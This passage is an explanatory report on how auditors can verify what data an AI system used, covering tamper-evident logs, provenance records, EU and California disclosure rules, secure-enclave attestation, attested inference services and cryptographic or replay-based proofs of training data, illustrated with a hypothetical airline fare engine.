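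The version history shows which version of the system was running at the time. It has to cover more than the model's weights because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the same model can behave differently after a change to its standing instructions, retrieval sources, memory or the rules that route requests between models.

Once the auditor knows the model's version, they can trace it back to the training data using engineering records described in a guide from the appliedAI Institute. Data versioning gives each dataset a unique identifier, experiment tracking links a model to the data it was trained on, and a run identifier lets someone reconstruct the process that produced the model. A training manifest lists the files used for training.

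| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request log | What the customer and the app sent | What the system added afterwards |
| Retrieval and tool-call logs | Which documents the system fetched and which services it consulted | Whether the output depended on them |
| Feature-store and database access logs | Which stored values the engine read, and when | What data went into those values |
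| Version history | Which model and settings were live | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Training manifest | Which files the operator says it trained on | Files missing from the list |

These records can show that the engine received a purchase history, but not that the fare depended on it. They provide stronger support for an operator's claim that it did not use the data. If complete access logs show that the engine never read a purchase history between January and March, then it did not look one up directly for any customer in that period. The auditor would still have to check whether the operator used purchase histories to compute stored values such as the "customer value" score, because the engine's logs would show only the score.

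### How a tamper-evident log works

Employees with administrator rights can often edit or delete ordinary logs. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible:

1. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous entry.
2. The system computes a hash of the new entry, including the earlier hash it contains.
3. At regular intervals, the operator lodges the latest hash with an outsider, such as an accountancy firm.
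4. The auditor later recomputes every hash in order and compares the last one with the lodged copy.

Here is a log with three entries, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Contents | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engine read seat demand | None | a41f |
| 2 | Engine read purchase history | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | Engine quoted $214 | 7c09 | e3b2 |

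The operator lodges e3b2, the hash of entry 3. Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to "Engine read route costs". Its hash changes to, say, 51d8, which doesn't match the 7c09 recorded in entry 3. If they update entry 3 to match, its hash changes too, perhaps to 9f60, and the auditor can see that this differs from the lodged value. Deleting entry 2 would cause the same problem.

Lodging a copy of the hash outside the company is essential, because a company that held the only copy could change entries and recompute the whole chain to hide it. The lodged copy protects only the entries written before it, so a company that lodges a hash once a week leaves up to a week of entries unprotected.

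Large logs often use a Merkle tree, which combines the entries' hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash remains. An auditor can then confirm that an entry is in a log of a million entries by computing about 20 hashes.

### False and missing entries

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the log entries since the operator lodged the hash, but not that the entries were true or complete when the system wrote them. If the system read a purchase history but recorded "seat demand", the hash would still match.

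Fraud detection records can be false even when they are stored on a blockchain, a shared log that several organisations hold copies of and extend by agreement. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (Wang, 2026) notes that if an insider approves a fraudulent payment and then logs it as approved by the fraud detection model, "the blockchain faithfully records the false information".

The paper proposes running the approval procedure itself on the blockchain. The model's fraud score and the main reasons for it must be recorded before any manager can approve the payment, and the program releases the money only after every approval. In a simulated case, a finance manager approved five payments, worth $50,000 in total, that the model had flagged. The warnings remained on the blockchain, whereas the manager could have deleted them from an ordinary system.

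This remedy works for payments because the program controls the money. It is harder to apply to a fare engine, which can read a database without leaving a record. Even for payments, the model runs on an ordinary server, and Wang acknowledges that someone who controlled the server could submit false scores.

Wang advises against a blockchain run by a single company, because the company's administrator could alter it much like an ordinary database, and prefers one that outside auditors help to run. The system handled about 200 payments a minute, probably far fewer than the fare searches a large airline receives, so storing an occasional hash on the blockchain seems more practical for fares.

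### Records that cover a model's whole life

Logs of individual quotes don't show how the operator prepared the training data. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a provenance framework, which records where data and models came from and what happened to them at each stage from data preparation to deployment. Software running alongside each stage hashes every input and output file, records what the stage did, signs the record and sends it to a tamper-evident log. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its input files, so an auditor can work backwards from the deployed model.

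The record for version 4.2 of the fare engine might identify a training file. That file's record might show that a program made it from the bookings database by deleting every column about the customer. The auditor would then know that the training file didn't contain the database's purchase histories.

Atlas is meant to expose tampering by cloud providers, websites that host models and data, and developers themselves. It assumes that whoever runs the log is honest, the people who check the records do it properly, the hardware and cryptography have no known flaws, and everyone keeps their signing keys safe. The signatures come from secure enclaves, which isolate a computation from the machine's owner.

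The first assumption is awkward for an audit because Spoczynski and colleagues expect model vendors to run some of the logs. An airline that ran the log for its own fare engine would be vouching for itself. The researchers also say the records can reveal data that a developer failed to declare, but the records can do this only for stages where the recording software was running. If a file arrives at the first recorded stage with no history, its hash shows that nobody has changed it since then but doesn't show where it came from.

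The Atlas prototype tracked the fine-tuning of two kinds of language model and added less than 8 percent overhead to training. It did not yet cover training spread across many machines, and its support for specialised AI chips was incomplete, so Atlas has not been shown to work for the largest models.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Few operators have to keep records this detailed. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. An ordinary fare engine doesn't appear to fall under either annex.

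These dates come from an amendment signed in July 2026. Under the text on EUR-Lex, a system on the market before its starting date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says that missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By then, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

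Even when Article 12 applies, the logs may not show which data sources a model used. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The European Commission's text of the article requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it requires a record of the reference database only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

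Logs may also be gone by the time an auditor asks for them. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a set of company compliance notes, puts the minimum retention period at six months for organisations using high-risk systems. The July amendment lets the EU's AI Office inspect premises, copy records and order companies to retain them. These powers cover AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

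The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training content. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, this duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and the AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* reports that providers of models already on the market when the duty took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The official template covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data, but asks for a narrative description instead of technical detail.

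California has required similar summaries since 1 January 2026. The law applies to generative AI systems made available since January 2022 and specifies 12 categories of information (Goodwin, 2026). These include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026).

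xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the law took effect. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, summarises its argument that the law forces it to disclose trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal judge refused to block enforcement in March. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI asked an appeals court on 18 November to reverse that decision, and that the court had not published a ruling by 28 November. The law therefore still applies, but it doesn't expressly require a list of individual works. A newspaper might learn that a developer collected news articles in 2024 without learning whether they included its own.

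### Checking that the records are complete

Financial auditors look for missing entries by starting outside the accounts. They might sample a warehouse's delivery notes and check that the ledger records each sale. Starting with the ledger would help them find invented sales, but not missing ones.

The same approach works for a request log. An auditor who has sent 300 fare requests can check whether all 300 appear. This check would probably expose a log that omits 1 percent of requests at random, assuming the operator logs test requests the same way as others. It provides little evidence about whether the separate database logs are complete.

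Auditors can also use network traffic for comparison. Vekaria and colleagues controlled the browser, so they could record what the browser assistants sent to their servers. Traffic between a fare engine and a customer database stays inside the airline's network, so an auditor would need the airline's network records. Those often show which machines exchanged data and how much, but not the contents.

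For training, Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which checks whether a company used its computing power as it says it did. Suppose a developer's bill shows 720,000 chip-hours (1,000 chips for 30 days), but its training logs account for only 600,000. The other 120,000 might be idle time, failed runs or an undisclosed training run. Compute accounting is difficult to do well, and it suits large language models better than fare engines, because retraining a small pricing model on purchase histories might take so little computing power that nobody would notice it in the total.

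Brundage and colleagues also recommend sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, and protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. The new training summaries could help auditors compare these documents. If a developer reports in its summary that it collected web pages until March 2026, but its internal manifest stops in December 2025, the auditor has a specific discrepancy to investigate.

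Some of these checks can rule out more than others. They judged that even an audit lasting several months, with samples of training logs and records of computing use, could miss an undisclosed training run. Detecting most major ones would take a multiyear audit with much fuller access, which might cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought such audits might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

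A mismatch between two records can also have an innocent cause. For example, the airline's website might reuse a fare it calculated a minute earlier, so the second customer's request would produce no new database entry. The auditor can check this by looking for the earlier request and the data the engine read to answer it.

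## Using remote attestation and secure enclaves

A log's hashes can't show that its entries were true when the system wrote them, so the auditor needs to know what software is writing the log. With remote attestation, a machine's hardware gives a remote party a signed statement of which software the machine loaded. An auditor who has read that software's code knows what it does with data and what it records.

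The statement is useful only if the machine's owner can't tamper with the software afterwards. The software therefore runs in a secure enclave, isolated from the owner. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so neither the airline's administrators nor the cloud company that rents out the machine should be able to read or alter it. Early enclaves protected single programs, but newer ones from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software). NVIDIA has extended the protection to GPUs, the chips that run most large models.

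### How an auditor checks a distant machine

Suppose the airline publishes the source code of its fare engine and says that this code runs in an enclave. The details vary between chip makers, but the check usually goes like this:

1. The auditor builds the program from the published code and computes its hash, say 5be0.
2. When the airline's machine starts the enclave, the processor hashes the firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware) and the program as it loads them. The results are called measurements.
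3. The auditor sends the machine a random number, so that the airline can't reply with an old report.
4. The processor signs the measurements and the random number with a secret key that the airline can't extract from the chip.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and confirms that the maker hasn't revoked them.
6. The auditor compares the program's measurement with 5be0.

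If someone had added a line that reads purchase histories, the measurement would be different, perhaps c914, and the last step would fail.

A model that runs on a GPU needs a second check. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes this check for NVIDIA's chips. The GPU signs its own report, and the checker downloads the values NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware and compares them with the report one by one. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

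### Code, model file and data

These checks establish which code ran. An auditor testing a claim about data also needs to know which model file the code loaded and which data entered the enclave, and the startup measurements may cover neither. In *Attestable Audits*, for example, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) had to load the model's weights after the enclave started, because including such large files in the starting image would have taken several times as much memory.

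| Fact | How it becomes part of the signed evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which code ran | The processor hashes the software as it loads | Whether the code has flaws that nobody noticed |
| Which model file the code loaded | The measured code hashes the weights before using them | What data the developer trained the model on |
| Which data entered | The measured code checks and records each input | Where the data came from and whether it is correct |

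Attestation covers data only if the measured code checks and records its inputs. Suppose an airline's published pricing code accepts a route, dates, seat demand and competitors' fares, and can't look up anything else. The auditor can then conclude that the pricing engine in that enclave never looked up any customer's purchase history. This is better evidence than a clean access log, which might be incomplete. If the code also accepts a free-text field called "context", the auditor would need a record of what the airline put in it.

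Data that never enters the enclave can still affect the inputs sent to it. If the airline computed its "customer value" score on an ordinary server and sent it to the enclave, the enclave would record the score accurately, but the purchase history used to compute it would still affect the fare. To rule out this indirect use, the auditor needs evidence about the program that computes the score and the data it reads.

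*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, distinguishes computational integrity from data integrity. Computational integrity means that the output came from running the stated program on the stated input. Data integrity means that the program fetched its data from the source it names. An enclave can support both, for example by connecting to a competitor's website itself and recording the fares it finds, but it can't establish that those fares are correct.

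### Linking the audited model to the one people use

An audit is of little use to customers if the operator later serves a different model. Without attestation, outsiders can only compare the model's answers statistically with those of the audited one. Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol that links the two models directly, for parties who don't trust one another. The model provider wants to keep its weights secret. The auditor wants to keep the test questions secret, so that the provider can't prepare for them, and shares them only with a regulator. The computers may belong to a cloud company that nobody trusts with either. The protocol has three stages:

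1. **Preparation.** The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions. If the model is too big for the enclave, a preparatory enclave can shrink it by storing each weight less precisely, which engineers call quantizing. It then signs a statement linking the hash of the original model to the hash of the smaller one.
2. **Audit.** The provider and the auditor encrypt the model and the test and upload them to an enclave. The enclave runs the test in a sealed-off area, so that neither party's code can interfere with the process. It signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to a single overall result, and publishes the statement in a public log.
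3. **Use.** A new enclave downloads the earlier statements from the log. The provider loads the model, and the enclave stops if the model's hash doesn't match. A user then sends an encrypted question and receives an answer with a signed statement that links the model, its audit result, the question and the answer.

If the audited fare model had the hash 83d1 and the airline later retrained it on purchase histories, the new file would have a different hash and the enclave would not run it. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a car company using the signed answers to prove in court that the model driving a car during an accident was the one that passed the audit. Each session also starts with empty memory and no permanent storage, so one customer's data can't remain in the enclave and influence the next customer's answer.

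The link is weaker if the provider audits the smaller model but serves the original. The signed statement proves that the smaller model was derived from the original, but the two may still behave differently. In the prototype, the smaller model answered 51.4 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the original, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once. An auditor who found that purchase history had no effect on the smaller model would still have to test the original.

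### What the protection costs

The prototype used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. They compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with an ordinary GPU:

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Ordinary GPU |
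|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct general-knowledge answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, a 200-token answer takes nearly two minutes in the enclave and about one second on the GPU. The enclave's tokens also cost about 48 times as much. (The paper's introduction puts the figure at 21.7, but the table shows that this is the ratio for the four-core processor without an enclave.)

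Most of this cost comes from running the model on a general-purpose processor. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10 percent slower, but it cost roughly twice as much per token because it needed a larger machine, part of which has to stay outside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version using protected GPUs might cost as little as five times the normal amount.

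Measurements on such GPUs are more encouraging. Schambach and colleagues ran the same Llama model on an NVIDIA H200 with and without its confidential mode. They report a throughput overhead of 62.8 percent when the GPU handled one request at a time and 35.0 percent when it handled 64. The overhead in the time to the first token fell from 38.3 to 11.2 percent as the prompts got longer. Even if the worst figure means that throughput fell by that much, the GPU would still run at more than a third of its normal speed, whereas the prototype on Amazon's processors ran at less than 1 percent of the speed of an ordinary GPU.

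Both studies used a model small enough for one chip. The overhead may be different for the largest models, which run across many GPUs. A fare engine might be small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and if so, the enclave's 10 percent overhead is a better guide than the comparison with a GPU.

### A design for grant applications

A public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications faces a similar problem to the airline. Applicants want to know that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on the documents they sent. The agency wants to keep the rules secret, so that nobody can write an application to suit the model. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes that an enclave produce a signed bundle for each application. It contains:

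- the hash of the file the applicant submitted;
- the hash of a cleaned version of that file;
- the hash of the model's complete input;
- measurements of the software, the model, the scoring rules and the prompt template;
- a timestamp from a trusted outside service;
- the model's output and its hash.

A human panel reads the output and makes the final decision.

The hash of the complete input is the most relevant to claims about data. In this design, the input is the agency's instructions, the scoring rules and the cleaned application, joined in a fixed order. An appeal board with permission to see all three could join them the same way, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the bundle. A match would show that the model received nothing else with that application, such as a note about the applicant's earlier rejections. A retrieval log could support the same conclusion only if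 the board knew the log was complete.

A separate program cleans each application outside the enclave, converting it to plain text and removing hidden text, comments and other material that could contain instructions to the model. If that program dropped a page by mistake, the enclave would accurately record and assess the shortened application. Comparing the first two hashes wouldn't expose the mistake, because cleaning changes the hash even when no page is lost. The auditor has to rerun the approved cleaning program on the original file and check that it gives the same result.

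The bundle also can't show what the model learned in training. If the agency had trained the model on past decisions that favoured large universities, every bundle would still pass the checks. Bicakci claims only that attestation can show that the approved model processed the unaltered input, and leaves fairness to other tests.

The checks also depend on who keeps the list of approved hashes. In the proposal, the agency signs the list when it adopts its policy and stores it in a public log, so it can't quietly change the list later. But the agency is then approving its own system. Bicakci would rather have a regulator or another independent body keep the list. Independence seems even more important for a private company such as an airline, which has a commercial reason to approve convenient changes. The paper reports no trial of the design, so its cost and reliability in a working agency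 are unknown.

### Which services offer attested inference

Companies that offer inference (running a trained model to produce answers) with attestation mostly want to assure customers that nobody at the company can read their data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running software listed in a public log, and outside researchers can inspect that software. Google and Meta also have such systems in production, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

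The largest sellers of model access have been slower to offer attested inference. Ansari's survey *Beyond Training* (10 September 2026) found that Google and Amazon rented out machines with enclaves but did not provide attested inference through their main model services, and that OpenAI and Anthropic did not document any attested inference. Ansari judged that the technology was ready and that the remaining obstacle was companies' product decisions.

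The survey relied on documents from May and was soon out of date. On 16 September the Canadian company Cohere announced a confidential version of Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate installation. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the models, so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or export customers' data.

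OpenAI followed on 25 November, when it began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and answers stay encrypted in attested hardware during processing, and that OpenAI has given no date for general release. The service is still in alpha, so few outsiders can examine it yet.

Anthropic has published research on confidential inference, but the product it announced in September works differently. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, the product stores a business's data in its own cloud account, encrypted with keys that belong to the business. This gives the customer control over stored data but doesn't prove what software processed a request.

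The survey also left out Microsoft's Azure, on the grounds that its OpenAI service largely repeats OpenAI's own. Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes the versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved. Several smaller companies also sell attested inference. Tinfoil says it runs each model on its own confidential GPU. Phala's *Private Inference* lists seven providers, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI, whose evidence customers can check in a common format. The evidence includes an attestation report and a signed receipt.

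If an airline used one of these services for its chatbot, the attestation would cover only the provider's machine. To test a claim that the chatbot ignores frequent flyers' profiles, the auditor would also need evidence about the airline's own software, which might add a profile to a customer's question before sending it to the provider.

### Trusting the chip, the code and the firmware

Attestation moves some of the auditor's trust from the operator to the chip maker, which has to design the enclave properly and keep its signing keys safe. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon supplied both the enclave technology and the cloud service. They suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. This makes a false result less likely to go unnoticed, but it also puts the weights and test questions on more hardware, and a flaw in any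 of it could leak them.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker, but Bicakci considers them too computationally demanding for large language models at present. *OpenPcc* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about cryptographic methods for keeping cloud inference confidential.

The code has to be reproducible, meaning that anyone who builds the published source gets a program with the same hash. Otherwise the auditor can confirm that the machine ran a certain file but not what the file does. A competent reviewer also has to read the source. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, found only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software behind several smaller services. Volunteers do much of the checking, and four of their reviews, including Miller's own, missed a flaw in one service's encryption.

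Software updates make verification harder because each one changes the measurement, and the auditor has to examine the changes before accepting the new value. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists updates among the unsolved problems but argues that attestation gives stronger guarantees than a written policy. A company that updates its fare engine every day might be able to publish a new hash each time, but an outside auditor could struggle to review every change.

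The firmware has to be current because researchers have broken the guarantees of some enclaves. Chip makers have responded with updates, which Bicakci describes as a partial remedy. Attestation reports cover the firmware as well as the program, so an auditor can reject a machine that lacks the latest fixes. NVIDIA also runs a service that auditors can use to check whether the company has revoked a GPU's certificate.

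Services can fail even when the chips work as intended. In November 2026, Phala and NEAR AI both reported security breaches that involved weaknesses in their software or its configuration, and both published accounts of what had happened. Miller concludes from the Phala case that an enclave helps only if the operator uses it, so a provider's statement that it has the right hardware is not enough.

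For the fare engine, an auditor should therefore require:

- a fresh report from every type of chip that handles the data, with current firmware and no revoked certificates;
- source code that reproduces the measured program, and measurements that include its settings;
- the hash of the model file the program loaded;
- a record of every input, made by the measured code, with separate evidence about any outside program that prepares those inputs;
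- a list of approved hashes that someone other than the airline maintains.

The measurements should cover both the fare engine and the virtual machine around it. Schambach and colleagues point out that a cloud administrator's ordinary management rights may extend inside a protected virtual machine, so their system measures the application separately and releases the keys to its data only after that check succeeds.

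The evidence also has to cover the whole period of the claim. A report from 3 February shows what one machine was running that day, while the airline's claim about purchase histories covers three months of quotes. Miller describes public logs that keep attestation reports and code changes so auditors can later check what ran on a given day. Signed receipts can connect individual quotes to those reports. If valid receipts exist for only 60 percent of the quotes, the auditor can't use attestation to support the claim for the other 40 percent.

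## Checking proofs of what a model was trained on

An attestation report can identify the model file a service loaded, but neither the report nor a hash of the list of training files can show which data produced the model's weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for a protocol that lets a developer convince an auditor that stated data produced a given set of weights. The protocol should nearly always pass a developer who reports the data honestly and fail one who misreports it.

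The most direct way to check what a model was trained on is to repeat the whole training run. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. Two runs on the same data also rarely produce identical weights, because of small variations in hardware. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that need much less computing power than the original training.

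### Seeds and recent memories

Under the 2023 proposal, the developer gives the auditor its training data, its code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The auditor has to keep all of this confidential.

Training normally starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order. Software generates both from a number called a seed. Choi and colleagues require the developer to compute the seed from the hashes of every item in the dataset and a number the developer chooses. Changing one comma in one document then changes the starting weights and the data order. If the developer later substituted a more acceptable dataset, the data order would change and no longer match the saved checkpoints.

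To check a developer's report of when a model trained on particular data, the auditor relies on temporary overfitting. A language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. Suppose the developer reports that the model trained on a batch of legal documents just before the ninth checkpoint. If that checkpoint predicts those documents no better than unseen text, the model probably didn't train on them then.

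Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and in published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. It was clearer in the larger models. By examining 1 percent of the data, they could tell when a developer had skipped as little as 5 percent of a training segment. Their tests took about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training.

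The overfitting test can examine only the data that the developer reports, so it can't reveal data that the developer omits. To find such data, Choi and colleagues had to retrain suspicious segments, and they acknowledged that this could miss small additions. The method therefore could not yet detect copyright violations and was of little use to a newspaper that suspected a developer of training on its archive.

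### Replaying steps at random

Retraining a segment is a form of replay. The auditor starts from the weights saved before a training step, runs the step again on the reported data, and compares the result with the weights saved afterwards, allowing for small numerical differences between machines.

The arithmetic is the same as for testing randomly chosen customers. If the auditor replays 1 percent of the steps, the developer can't predict which ones, and a replay always recognises a false step, the probabilities are:

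| False steps | Probability of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Random replay is therefore much better at detecting a large collection than a single document. Each step of the GPT-2 run covered about 490,000 tokens, so an undeclared archive of a billion tokens would take up at least 2,000 steps, and the auditor would almost certainly catch one. A single article would fit in one step, and the auditor would miss it 99 times out of 100.

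### Training Witnesses

The auditor in the 2023 scheme needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training, and the developer has to save many large checkpoints. Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, moves the replay to the developer's own machines. Software running alongside the training does the following at each step:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the batch of data and the optimizer's state, which is a set of running figures that affect how far each weight moves.
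2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new state.
3. It computes a random number from these records to decide whether to replay the step. The developer can't learn the decision before committing to the records.
4. If it selects the step, it runs the step again and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and adds it to a chain of hashes like the one in a tamper-evident log. It uses each signing key only once.

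Recording billions of weights in full at every step would be too slow, so the software multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table of random numbers and hashes the product to make a fingerprint. Liu and Sharma prove that a change can leave the product the same only if it alters many weights at once, which makes the change easier to find in a spot check. The mathematical guarantee is weaker for changes made directly to the weights than for false training steps in general, but in tests the fingerprint still caught changes designed to escape it.

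The data fingerprint contains a hash for every run of consecutive tokens of a chosen length. A newspaper's expert could compute the same hashes for an article and search the fingerprint for them. A match is evidence that the text was in the training data. If nothing matches, that supports a claim that the developer excluded the article, because the replays also check that undeclared data didn't shape the weights. Membership inference can't provide comparable evidence of absence. The hash search finds only exact matches, however, so it would miss a paraphrase of the article.

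How much an auditor can check depends on what the developer discloses. With both the training data and the weights, the auditor can detect undeclared data and false claims that the developer withheld something. With the weights alone, the system can detect only undeclared data, such as benchmark questions. The system can't check for either problem in a model available only through an online service, so an auditor of a closed commercial model would first need its weights.

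Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. By replaying 1 percent of training steps, it detected with near certainty when data had been substituted, added or removed in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model, which is a lower standard than detecting every article. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. An auditor can check the record on a single processor core as it arrives, without storing all of it.

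These overheads are low enough for a developer to accept, but the researchers measured them over only 100 million tokens. The test setup also reduced the overheads by letting the software copy data while the GPUs were communicating, so they might differ in a run on thousands of chips.

The results depend on several assumptions, most importantly that the developer can't forge or modify the program that performs the replays and signs the records, even though it runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma protect this program by obfuscating its code, and they describe their safeguards for the surrounding Python software as best-effort. A version that proves the program's behaviour cryptographically would require less trust but run more slowly. Liu and Sharma also assume that each run gets only one registered attempt, since a developer who could keep retrying might eventually avoid every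 inspection.

The auditor must also have the starting weights and trust that they contain no hidden information. That trust is reasonable for random weights generated from a published seed. But if the run starts from an existing language model, nobody can tell from its weights whether it was already trained on the newspaper's archive, so the record would support a claim only about the later training.

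### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Developers may be unwilling to show an auditor their data or weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used.

The developer first publishes hashes of the dataset and the weights, so that it can't change them later. Software then rewrites the training as a long list of equations between whole numbers. For example, it can show that 17 divided by 5 rounds down to 3 by showing that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder, 2, is less than 5. The software combines the equations into polynomials, which the auditor tests at random points. If any equation is false, the test fails at nearly every point, so the auditor can be confident in the result without seeing the numbers.

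*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that uses this approach. The developer first proves that training on the committed dataset produced the committed weights. An auditor can then submit a program, such as a search for copyrighted works, and the developer returns the output with a proof that the program ran on the same data and weights. The auditor learns the output and the model's architecture, but not the contents of the dataset.

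The researchers tested ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, an image classifier small enough to run on a phone, and on a small film recommender. They estimated that an audit would cost as little as $108 for image classification and $10 for recommendations. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At the fastest setting, one machine would need about 550 days to prove training on a million images one by one.

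Larger models make the problem worse. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system from 2024 took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an older image classifier. Proving the full training of a large language model this way is impractical with current techniques.

Fine-tuning is more manageable, especially with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied zero-knowledge proofs to LoRA fine-tuning of LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) added information about where the data came from, by hashing each training example's text together with labels for its source, licence and preparation. The developer proves that each training step used only examples from the committed dataset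 and followed the declared procedure. The developer can also prove that the training met a quota, such as a limit of 5 percent on medical examples.

Akgül and colleagues report that proving each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, depending on how many weights LoRA added, and that checking the final proof took less than 200 milliseconds. At those speeds, 10,000 steps would take about two to four days if the developer proved them one after another. Doubling the length of the training texts raised the 16.8-second figure to 40 seconds. These results need some caution because the reported settings aren't quite consistent. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but the paper gives results for passes of 10,000.

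*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs of training don't hide the training procedure, because the auditor needs to know which procedure the proof covers. Some developers would rather not reveal it, since it is often a trade secret.

A proof of training may also cover something narrower than the training data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover each training step from proofs of a single property of training. Liang and colleagues' system is of the second kind. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Proving the model's main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with 13 billion. The time doesn't depend on how long training lasted.

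The system is fast because its proof leaves out the training steps, so the proof doesn't show which data the developer used. An auditor could choose a disputed article and get a reliable score for it without seeing the weights. But using that score to judge whether the model was trained on the article would still be membership inference, with the usual problems of finding comparable texts.

### Sampling a cloud company's work

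Many businesses pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model on their data and never see the weights. An airline, for example, might send a file of past bookings with every column about the customer deleted, and want to confirm that the company trained the fare engine on that file. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, which is designed for this situation and combines random replay with secure enclaves.

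The cloud company trains the model on ordinary GPUs. AFTune divides the work into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The company saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the airline. After training, the airline picks some blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them and compares the results. The enclave holds only one block at a time, so it can check models far too large to fit inside it. The weights never leave the cloud company.

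For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, recording this evidence made training take 11 to 36 percent longer. It also took 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for only 2,048 training examples, which could become a problem in long runs. Checking a block took between 21 and 122 seconds. The chance of detecting a problem depended heavily on which blocks the client chose. These are Jin and colleagues' calculations for the Llama model, with blocks of four layers and eight steps:

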